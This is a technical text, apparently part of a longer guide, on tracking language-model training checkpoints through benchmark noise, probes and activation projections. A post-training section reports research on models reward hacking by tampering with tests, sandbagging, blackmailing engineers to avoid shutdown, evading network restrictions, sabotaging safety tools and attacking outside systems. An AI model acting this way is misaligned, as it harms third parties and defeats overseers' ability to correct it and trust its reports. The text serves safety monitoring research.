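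Many tasks, such as writing a worked solution to a mathematics problem, have a correct answer but no obvious wrong answer to compare it with. For these, developers can log the likelihood of the reference answer, usually in bits per byte. However, this likelihood can rise without the model getting any better at telling good answers from bad ones. The same study, for example, adapts a creativity test in which people name words that are as different in meaning as possible. Early checkpoints rarely produce suitable words, so the researchers listed ten words in the prompt and computed the probability of all 120 possible sets of three. These probabilities rose during training as the models got better at repeating words from the prompt, but the ten most divergent sets had just under a tenth of the total probability both at the start and at the end. A model with no preference would give them 10/120,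 or 8.3 per cent. Where plausible wrong answers exist, their likelihood is worth logging too.

Developers can score multiple-choice questions in two ways. They can compute the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question, which works fairly early in training but favours short or common answers unless the score corrects for this. They can also list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. This second method also requires the model to match each letter to its option, and until it can, developers may learn nothing from its accuracy about what it knows.

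Suppose one item asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the developers present it four times so that "carbon dioxide" appears once beside each letter. Suppose also that the model gives the letter A a 2-nat advantage whatever the question, and that training gradually adds a bonus to the letter beside "carbon dioxide".

| Bonus for the correct letter | Probability of the correct letter when it is A | When it is B, C or D | Average over the four versions | Accuracy |
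|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1.5 nats | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 25% |
| 2.5 nats | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 100% |

At the first two checkpoints, the model always chooses A, so its accuracy is exactly at chance, although the average probability of the correct letter has nearly doubled. Accuracy then jumps to 100 per cent when the bonus passes 2 nats. In a test with many items, the bonus would overtake the preference for A at different times for different items, so accuracy would rise more gradually.

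Tests in which the model writes a short answer are the closest to how people use a finished model, but they are usually the last to show progress. A program compares the answer with a reference or, for code, runs it. An answer can fail because the model used the wrong format or didn't stop, even if it contains the right number. If the model samples its answers at random, the score also varies between attempts. Coding tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works. Making more attempts per problem gives a steadier estimate.

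### Sampling error and repeated items

A score on $n$ items is an estimate of how the model would do on all items of that kind. If its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When developers test two checkpoints on separate sets of $n$ items, the difference between the scores has to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

to be distinguishable from zero at the 95 per cent level. At 50 per cent accuracy, this comes to 6.2 percentage points for sets of 500 items and 1.4 points for sets of 10,000. A true change of exactly that size would still go undetected half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. To detect a change in four comparisons out of five, it has to be about 8.9 points with 500 items, or 2.0 points with 10,000.

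Scoring the same items at every checkpoint lowers these thresholds. When two checkpoints are compared, items with the same result at both cancel out, so only those whose result changes contribute to the error. If a share $f$ of the $n$ items change, the threshold is about $1.96\sqrt{f/n}$. With 500 items of which 10 per cent change, it falls from 6.2 points to 2.8. A difference is then detectable if 32 of the 50 changed items go from wrong to right and 18 go from right to wrong. With 10,000 items and the same 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.6 points. Neighbouring checkpoints usually agree on most items, so the threshold falls most for these comparisons, where developers most need it to be low.

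Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a tool for testing models under development, reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that can reliably be told from noise. It also compares two checkpoints' results question by question, which can reveal small changes that the average hides.

When the same items are repeated, any peculiarity of the set affects every measurement. A gain on 500 particular questions may not extend to similar ones, especially if the developers have spent months adjusting the training data to improve that score. They can guard against this by keeping a second set that they don't use until the end.

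### Signal and noise

A model's score also moves up and down as training proceeds, and a larger test doesn't remove this fluctuation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of 1B models. Their aim was to find out which benchmarks let developers choose training data on the basis of small, cheap models. For a benchmark on which models $j$ and $k$ score $m_j$ and $m_k$, they defined

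$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last } n \text{ checkpoints}}{\text{their mean}},$$

and took the ratio of the two. The signal compares final scores across models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise comes from single training runs. Suppose 25 models score between 30 and 36 per cent with a mean of 33, and the last checkpoints of each vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. If those means are also near 33, the signal is 0.18, the noise is 0.015 and the ratio is 12.

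Heineman and colleagues analysed 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (the abstract gives 375, the introduction 465). The most important group contains models with 60M to 1.3B parameters, trained on 25 collections of text. The researchers used a second group, with 190M to 3.2B parameters, to predict the scores of 7B and 13B models. They also used the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, as well as 73 other open models.

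They trained twenty more 1B models to compare sources of noise, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the data in a different order. Across benchmarks, the variation over the last few checkpoints of a run correlated closely with the variation between starting parameters ($R^2$ = 0.82) and between data orders ($R^2$ = 0.86). A developer with a single run can therefore use its last few checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy. But variation within a run may still differ in size from variation between runs, so estimating a false-alarm rate requires repeated runs.

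Heineman and colleagues mainly tested the ratio against decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs of text collections for which the small models trained on them ranked in the same order as the 1B models. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, but the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose this measure of signal from more than twenty candidates for having the highest correlation, although many of the others gave similar results. Noise had a correlation of 0.65 with the error in predicting the 13B model's scores from smaller models.

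They then tried three ways to improve a benchmark. One was to keep only the subtasks with the best ratios. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, 16 subtasks had a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Faulty questions may partly explain this, since ten of 20 MMLU subtasks with errors in at least 5 per cent of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Another way was to average each model's score over several late checkpoints, which raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent.

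The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer. The table compares the two for 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens, with decision accuracy measured from 150M to 1B.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
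| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

With the usual score, a 150M model was no better than chance at predicting which text collection would produce the better 1B model on either mathematics benchmark. The change improved decision accuracy on 90 per cent of the benchmarks, but reduced the error in predicting the 13B model's scores on only 73 per cent. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, that error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent.

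These results concern comparisons between models. For someone monitoring a single run, the relevant signal is the change between two points in that run. Developers also need to remove any steady trend before calculating the noise, because a score that climbs smoothly has a large standard deviation without being noisy. The last checkpoints probably understate the noise in the middle of a run, when the learning rate is higher and the parameters move further between measurements. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise but spreads a sudden change over several measurements and delays detection.

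### How the Olmo 3 team chose its tests

Ettinger and colleagues applied this method when they built OlmoBaseEval, the set of 43 tasks that guided the development of Olmo 3. They first grouped similar tasks, because their average score is steadier than any single score. To measure similarity, they collected about 23,000 benchmark results from 70 outside models and treated two tasks as similar if the models ranked in a similar order on both. A clustering algorithm merged the closest tasks step by step, and the team then moved a few by hand so that each group had one format. The six final groups were: science and technical multiple choice, other multiple choice, questions with written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

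Next they checked the range of model sizes for which each test is informative. They ran the candidate tests on 25 small models from the OLMo 2 project and on the 70 outside models, which together covered training budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Many tests become informative only at the larger budgets, and some stop being useful when scores approach the limit set by errors in the answer key. The team therefore made two suites. The easy suite, for trial models of up to about 1B parameters, uses bits per byte. The main suite, for the full pretraining run and mid-training, uses the ordinary scores. Someone choosing items for a new run can do the same with a public checkpoint suite, keeping items whose scores are above chance by the stage of interest and still have room to rise.

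They measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal on ten outside models trained with similar compute. They replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where these existed. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, because models kept switching between mostly "yes" and mostly "no". If 60 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches from always "yes" to always "no" falls from 60 to 40 per cent without losing any knowledge. Adding questions would measure that fall more precisely but would not prevent it. Heineman and colleagues also cite BoolQ as a test with low sampling error but high noise between checkpoints.

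The team repeated the analysis for mid-training, using checkpoints from five preliminary runs. They found that CruxEval, which tests whether models can predict the inputs and outputs of programs, was noisy enough to disturb the average code score. They reported it separately because no other task measured that ability, and made the remaining code scores less noisy by sampling more attempts per problem. The team excluded four other benchmarks from all decisions and did not run Olmo 3 on them before its release.

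### Locating transitions in three 1B models

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used minimal pairs to find out when three models of about 1B parameters learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. At each checkpoint they measured accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, or on its multilingual counterpart MultiBLiMP. They also computed the cosine similarity between every two checkpoints' middle-layer activations on the test sentences. A value near 1 means the two checkpoints represent the same text with vectors that point in almost the same direction. They plotted both measurements against training tokens and looked for shifts in either one.

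| Model | Agreement accuracy | Middle-layer activations | Checkpoints chosen (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | From about 50% at 128M to above 90% at 4B, with a smaller bend at 1B | Changed greatly over the same interval | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B |
| OLMo-1B | Rose at 2B, adjusted again at 4B, mostly flat after 33B | Still changing up to 3T | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T |
| BLOOM-1B (a multilingual model) | Jumped at 6B, by different amounts in different languages; flat after 55B | Small changes up to 341B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B |

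The bend in Pythia's curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some kinds of subject-verb agreement before others. It seems to learn agreement with irregular plural subjects first, as in "the women are", and then agreement across a distracting clause by 4 billion tokens. Plotting each type of item separately would show this directly.

The dates are only as precise as the checkpoint spacing allows. The token counts appear to be based on 2 million tokens per Pythia batch, which puts the first three chosen checkpoints at steps 64, 512 and 2,000. Between steps 512 and 2,000, Pythia has only one saved checkpoint, at step 1,000. For OLMo-1B, the rise at 2 billion tokens may have begun well before that point if there is no earlier trained checkpoint, as is the case for the 0724 version.

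Once accuracy levels off, only the activations show further change, and a lower cosine similarity is hard to interpret. The vectors may have rotated while later layers adjusted to match, leaving the computation much the same. Bayazit and colleagues investigated this with crosscoders, networks that learn a single list of features from the activations of several checkpoints at once. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would reduce the preference for the correct verb. In Pythia-1B, some features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens and others mainly at the end of training, although accuracy was about the same at both points. Early features often responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones to broader categories such as prepositions. This is moderate evidence that the computation kept changing, though the effects are gradient-based approximations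 and the researchers labelled the features by hand from example texts. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the method suits a closer look at a few checkpoints chosen using measurements that need less compute.

### Snapshot tests during post-training

In post-training, developers also need to know whether a model is picking up unwanted behaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward during reinforcement learning without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. A broader concern is misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

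*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. One problem that surfaced was agentic misalignment, a tendency in fictional dilemmas to take harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the system card (Anthropic's published safety report on the model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another model graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging and refusals. The transcripts came from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final model. The check relies partly on the assumption that a sandbagging model would sometimes mention it in its visible reasoning, and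 thezvi doubts that this will remain true of more capable models.

A sample of 1,000 can also miss rare behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used tools that summarize transcripts in stages to review several hundred thousand of them from reinforcement learning. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. At the first rate, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of containing no attempts. A sample needs about 6,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one attempt, and about 30,000 to have the same chance of including a success. For behaviour this rare, training transcripts are a better source than a small test set, since the run produces them anyway.

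Reward hacking may also be a warning sign of wider changes. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic had used these environments in developing Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely. Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but not how often it would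 in an ordinary run. The result still gives developers a reason to plot the rate of hacking in training episodes beside misalignment test results at each snapshot, to see whether hacking rises first.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic researchers trained to hack rewards and then placed in simulations of recent incidents in which AI models had attacked outside computer systems without permission. The paper reports that this model took part in the attacks in every simulation, while the checkpoint from before the hacking training never made an unauthorized attack. But it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the later model was misaligned. A flat curve on such evaluations is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a snapshot suite should include situations in which a model would benefit from hacking.

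Developers also have to read the results in time. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July 2026 it disclosed three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that the scan had missed. They included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this evidence about seven months after the test, too late to inform any decision about that training run.

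A result from one snapshot may not hold for the released model either. METR tested an early version of a later Claude model, and thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this version was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released.

Outsiders can learn from these accounts that Anthropic tests unfinished models and what some of the tests found, but they can't plot how behaviour changed during training. The rates for Mythos Preview are totals over training episodes, so they don't show whether attempts were becoming more common. The sandbagging sample for Opus 4.6 mixes snapshots with the final model, so a single overall rate would not show a change between them. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with earlier releases. For example, it reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single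 requests than for Claude Opus 5, but this comparison doesn't show when in a run the change happened. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which has a section on reward hacking and evidence from training, appeared with redactions. In it, Anthropic also cautions that it lacked high confidence that it had drawn out the model's full capacity for sabotage, so a low score could reflect a weak test.

Claude's intermediate checkpoints are not public, so outsiders cannot run the missing tests on them. They can run similar tests on the fine-tuning checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, though its post-training was much smaller in scale. For closed models, it would help a lot if developers published a short table giving the training step of each snapshot, the number of transcripts examined and the number that showed the behaviour.

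## Linear probes on internal activations

A behavioural test shows only what a model does in the situations its developers thought to include. Developers can also look for changes in the model's activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier that they train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from these activations, without changing the model. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new texts, a weighted sum of the activations carries information about it, whether or not that information affects the model's behaviour.

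### The procedure

1. Collect texts with and without the property, ideally as minimal pairs. Divide them into a training set and a test set, keeping both members of each pair on the same side.
2. Run a checkpoint on every text and save the activation vector $h_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. For each layer, fit a weight vector $w_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ on the training set, so that $1/(1+e^{-(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell)})$ estimates the probability that the text has the property.
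4. Score each probe on the test set.
5. Repeat at every checkpoint with the same texts, division and settings.

A probe's score can be accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property gets a higher output than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold.

A probe's performance depends heavily on which layer it is trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters. The best layer was always 64 to 80 per cent of the way through the network. Performance also depends on the number of labelled texts. A probe on one layer of the 7B model needed about 100 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, compared with about 1,800 for a probe on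 the 0.5B model. If developers add labels partway through a run, the score can therefore improve without any change in the model.

### Refitting the probe or keeping an old one

Developers can train a new probe at each checkpoint or keep using one from an earlier checkpoint. Training a new probe shows how well a linear classifier can read a property from the current activations, while reusing an earlier one shows whether that probe's weights still work.

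In a two-dimensional example, true statements have activations at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If training rotates the points to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the frozen probe gives every statement the same output, while a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. If training instead adds 3 to the first coordinate of every point, the frozen probe labels every statement true. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but its AUROC stays at 1 because true statements still get higher outputs than false ones.

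| Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The old direction still separates the examples |
| Steady | Falls | The information remains, but the activations have moved |
| Falls | Falls | The property has become harder to read linearly |
| Falls | Steady | The new probe fits badly, since the old weights show that a good linear classifier exists |

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters, did so in 43 per cent. Across all updates, the rate was 57 per cent for probes that detect personal information, but only 8 per cent for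 probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard frozen probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10, but quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

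A probe can detect far fewer cases at a low false-positive rate even when its AUROC falls only slightly. In Duan's tests, the median AUROC of the probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning can also make a frozen probe stale. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B as it trained on coding tasks. They probed for an association stated earlier in the prompt, such as which task belongs to which person. Accuracy fell from 86 to 71 per cent for a probe frozen at the base model, and from 86 to 79 per cent for refitted probes. Refitting therefore recovered roughly half of the frozen probe's loss. The rest may reflect information that became harder to read, but another set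 of measurements from the same training release showed no trend in the refitted probe's accuracy.

The scores of both the frozen and refitted probes are worth logging, since fitting a probe takes little compute once the activations are saved. During pretraining, when activations change a lot, a probe frozen at the previous checkpoint is more informative than one frozen at the start. A sudden drop in its score marks an interval in which the representation changed quickly, even if the refitted probe's score is flat.

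### Early saturation

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, were among the first to apply this procedure to a whole pretraining run. They trained a separate probe for each of the 32 layers of LLM360 Amber at each of 360 checkpoints. The probes predicted whether a statement was true, toxic, stereotyped, or privacy-sensitive, and whether it contained typing errors. Accuracy rose early in training, then fluctuated for the rest of the run, and was highest in the middle layers.

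Qian and colleagues concluded that models encode concepts of trustworthiness early in pretraining, but some of the labels support only a weaker claim. For "robustness", the probes had to detect sentences in which the researchers had randomly changed the case of 5 per cent of the letters, and a model can represent odd capitalization without being robust to it.

A probe whose accuracy plateaus early in a run can't show what changes later. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined this problem in the early-training rerun of OLMo 2 1B, using all 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000. The main probe separated sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy over the 16 layers rose from 59 per cent at step 0 to 73 per cent at step 1,000 and 94 per cent at step 4,000, then stayed near 95 per cent for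 the remaining 32,000 steps.

Reblitz-Richardson compared this probe with three others and defined the onset of each as the first checkpoint where its average accuracy was at least 70 per cent. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

| Probe | Difference within a pair | Words-only classifier | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
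| Moral vocabulary | One morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 86% | Step 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | One adjective ("excellent" or "terrible") | 80% | Step 2,000 | 98% |
| Morality from context | Milder words whose significance depends on the sentence (lying to "protect" or "humiliate" someone) | 63% | Step 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | Word order, agreement or a misplaced auxiliary verb | 59% | Step 6,000 | 77% |

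The probes succeed in exactly the order of their words-only scores, starting with the one whose labels are easiest to guess from vocabulary. The order therefore doesn't show that the model learned morality before grammar. The onsets are also approximate. For morality from context, the onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random splits of the data, and Reblitz-Richardson used only one split for each of the other probes.

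### Measuring fragility

To recover information after accuracy levels off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and recorded how much noise each probe could tolerate. The critical noise for layer $\ell$ is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal{S} : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell+\varepsilon) < \tau\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the trained probe, $A$ is its accuracy, $\tau$ is 0.6, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a list of noise levels from 0.1 to 100. A representation is fragile if a small amount of noise brings accuracy below 60 per cent.

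For a linear probe, the effect of the noise has a simple form. Let $m_i$ be the distance of test item $i$ from the probe's decision boundary, counted as negative if the item is on the wrong side. The noise moves the item towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the expected accuracy is

$$A(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

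where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every item lies at distance $m$ on the correct side, accuracy reaches 60 per cent when $\sigma$ is about $3.9m$. Two probes can both have perfect accuracy while one tolerates ten times as much noise because its examples lie ten times as far from the boundary.

This also makes the raw measurement misleading when activations differ in size. If every activation doubles in size, the distances between examples and the critical noise double too, although the examples are no better separated relative to their size. In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size of an activation (its root mean square) grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. The late layers therefore looked much more robust, with critical noise 14.7 times that of the early layers at step 10,000.

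Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling the activations to the same root mean square at each layer and checkpoint, then retraining the probes. This lowered the ratio between late and early layers to between 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training. The remaining difference may not reflect robustness either, because the correction equalizes the size of the activations but not how they spread across directions.

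Rescaling also removed the apparent decline in critical noise over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average raw value fell from 18.3 to 4.7, as if the representation were growing steadily more fragile, but the rescaled average went from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers and considers raw values safe within one layer, including across checkpoints. Given this result, however, anyone tracking a run should rescale at every checkpoint.

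The remaining evidence that fragility adds information comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned it separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74 or 75 per cent in all three cases. After rescaling, the critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the fables and the repeated statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91 and barely excluded zero. Each condition had only one fine-tuning run.

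The study has a single author, covers only OLMo models, and uses 200 to 240 sentence pairs per property. For morality from context, each test set held 40 pairs, or 80 sentences. At 77 per cent accuracy, the standard error for one layer is almost 5 percentage points. The saturation is still clear, but developers would need larger tests and repeated training runs before they could rely on fragility as an alarm.

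### Controls

High probe accuracy can have several uninteresting causes, and each calls for its own control.

**Lexical baselines.** A classifier that sees only word counts shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. Wu and Wei ran one on 14 publicly available safety datasets and found AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 with only 32 labels. During a training run, probe scores on such datasets would saturate almost immediately. For this baseline too, both members of a minimal pair must stay in the same data split, or the words they share will distort its score.

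**Transfer to new constructions.** Developers can train the probe on some kinds of sentence and test it on another kind with different key words. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences about morality in context came in four kinds, which varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Probes on the final OLMo 2 1B model, trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, averaged 85 per cent accuracy. The words-only classifier scored 60 per cent on the same test. These results are much better evidence that the model combines information across a sentence than the onset dates are. In the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy rose from 55 per cent at step 0 to 78 per cent at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82 per cent from step 9,000.

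**Random labels.** A probe with thousands of weights may succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. Wu and Wei describe, but did not run, a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can only learn them word by word. If it does nearly as well as the original probe, the original result may also depend on word identity.

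**Untrained models.** A network with random parameters still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn from vocabulary and may score above chance at step 0. Choosing the best layer inflates the score further. When Reblitz-Richardson divided the moral vocabulary test into six topics, the best layer of the untrained model scored between 62.5 and 75 per cent on each. Each topic had only 16 test sentences, and random guessing would often score that well at least once in 16 attempts at such a test. As with slices of text, developers should choose the layer on separate data or before the run.

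### Harder items late in training

With harder items, probes can keep improving throughout pretraining. Wu and Wei built such items from facts in a public database. A true statement and its false counterpart differ only in the answer, and each false answer is true of someone else, so the words alone give little indication of which statement is true. Wu and Wei used a million labelled statements to train new probes on 11 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and 32B and on one 7B checkpoint from the end of mid-training. The table gives the probe error (1 minus AUROC).

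| Model | Early checkpoint | End of pretraining | End of mid-training | Released base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.151 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.177 (step 15,000) | 0.103 | — | 0.072 |

For the 7B model, mid-training lowered the error by 30 per cent in about 48,000 steps, after more than 1.4 million steps of pretraining. As with the how-to scores of OLMo 2 1B, this improvement followed a change of data. The checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether any of the improvement was abrupt. Wu and Wei treat these results as supplementary to their main study of finished models and report them only for true and false statements.

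Few developers would run a million statements through every checkpoint, but a smaller set can still reveal changes in how easily a probe finds the property. On the released 7B base model, the probe's error was about 0.21 with 1,000 labels and 0.111 with a million. After supervised fine-tuning, it fell to about 0.16 and 0.096, respectively. The absolute improvement was larger with 1,000 labels, so fine-tuning seems to have made the distinction between true and false statements easier to find, as well as slightly clearer.

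### Information that does not determine the output

A probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model answers incorrectly. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that paired six entities with six one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. They ran 400 trials at four checkpoints and checked whether a probe could identify the correct task when the model answered incorrectly. They also checked whether the model had assigned the correct task a probability of at least one in six, the chance of picking it at random from the tasks in the prompt.

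| Step | Model errors | Probe correct, model probability at least 1/6 | Probe correct, model probability below 1/6 | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 11 | 64 | 255 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 10 | 64 | 247 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 22 | 134 | 150 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 78 | 147 | 47 |

The probe was correct on 23 per cent of the examples the model got wrong at step 1,000, and on 83 per cent of those it got wrong at the end of training. The model's error rate fell only from 83 to 68 per cent. Someone who logged only the probe's accuracy would have greatly overestimated what the model could do.

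One explanation is that later layers lose the information before the model produces its answer. The counts don't establish this, because the information may reach the output without changing which answer scores highest. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the score for A is always 0, while the score for B is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always chooses A, but anyone who reads the score for B can tell which answer is correct.

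They tested for such a loss by training one classifier on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate tasks. On 193 errors at the last checkpoint, the classifier trained on activations was correct 14 per cent of the time and the one trained on scores 18 per cent, so the activations offered no detectable advantage. Both classifiers did poorly, probably because the test used new prompt wording and there were only 20 training examples per task, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of information.

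Interventions provide more direct evidence about whether a model uses the information a probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations away from the model's wrong answer and towards the answer that the probe had read. This corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 56 of 298 at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at step 143,000. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected 21 errors at step 143,000. Pushing towards the correct answer instead of the probe's already corrected 239 errors at step 8,000. The later layers could therefore respond to the right signal early in training, and much of the later gain may come from better answers from the probe. A successful push shows only that the direction can influence the output. The unmodified model may rely on something else, which other researchers have tested on models that match brackets.

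Probes would be more useful for monitoring if their accuracy rose before the model's behaviour changed. In a separate analysis of every public Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy rose from 26 to 97 per cent, while the model's own accuracy reached 61 per cent. They found no reliable difference in when the two began to rise. Although the start of the probe's rise is hard to date because its accuracy was already above chance at the first checkpoint, the result does not support using this probe as an early warning.

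### Projections onto trait directions

During fine-tuning, developers can track a trait such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth) without training a new classifier at each checkpoint. They compute one direction in advance from examples with and without the trait, then measure how far the model's average activation moves along it:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad s_t = \frac{(\bar h_t - \bar h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

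Here $\bar h_t$ is the average activation at one layer over a fixed set of prompts at step $t$, and $\bar h_0$ is the same average before fine-tuning. Each measurement needs only one pass over the prompts and a dot product, with no answers to generate or grade, so the projection can be logged often, as can scores computed from attention patterns.

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors applied this method to traits including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The researchers instructed a model to show or avoid each trait, and used the difference between its average activations as the direction for that trait. They then fine-tuned two open chat models of 7B and 8B parameters on many datasets, some of which produced these traits unintentionally. The shift in activations along each direction correlated with the change in the corresponding behaviour, with coefficients from 0.76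 to 0.97. Because the comparison was between separately fine-tuned models, it doesn't show whether the shift comes before the change in behaviour within a training run.

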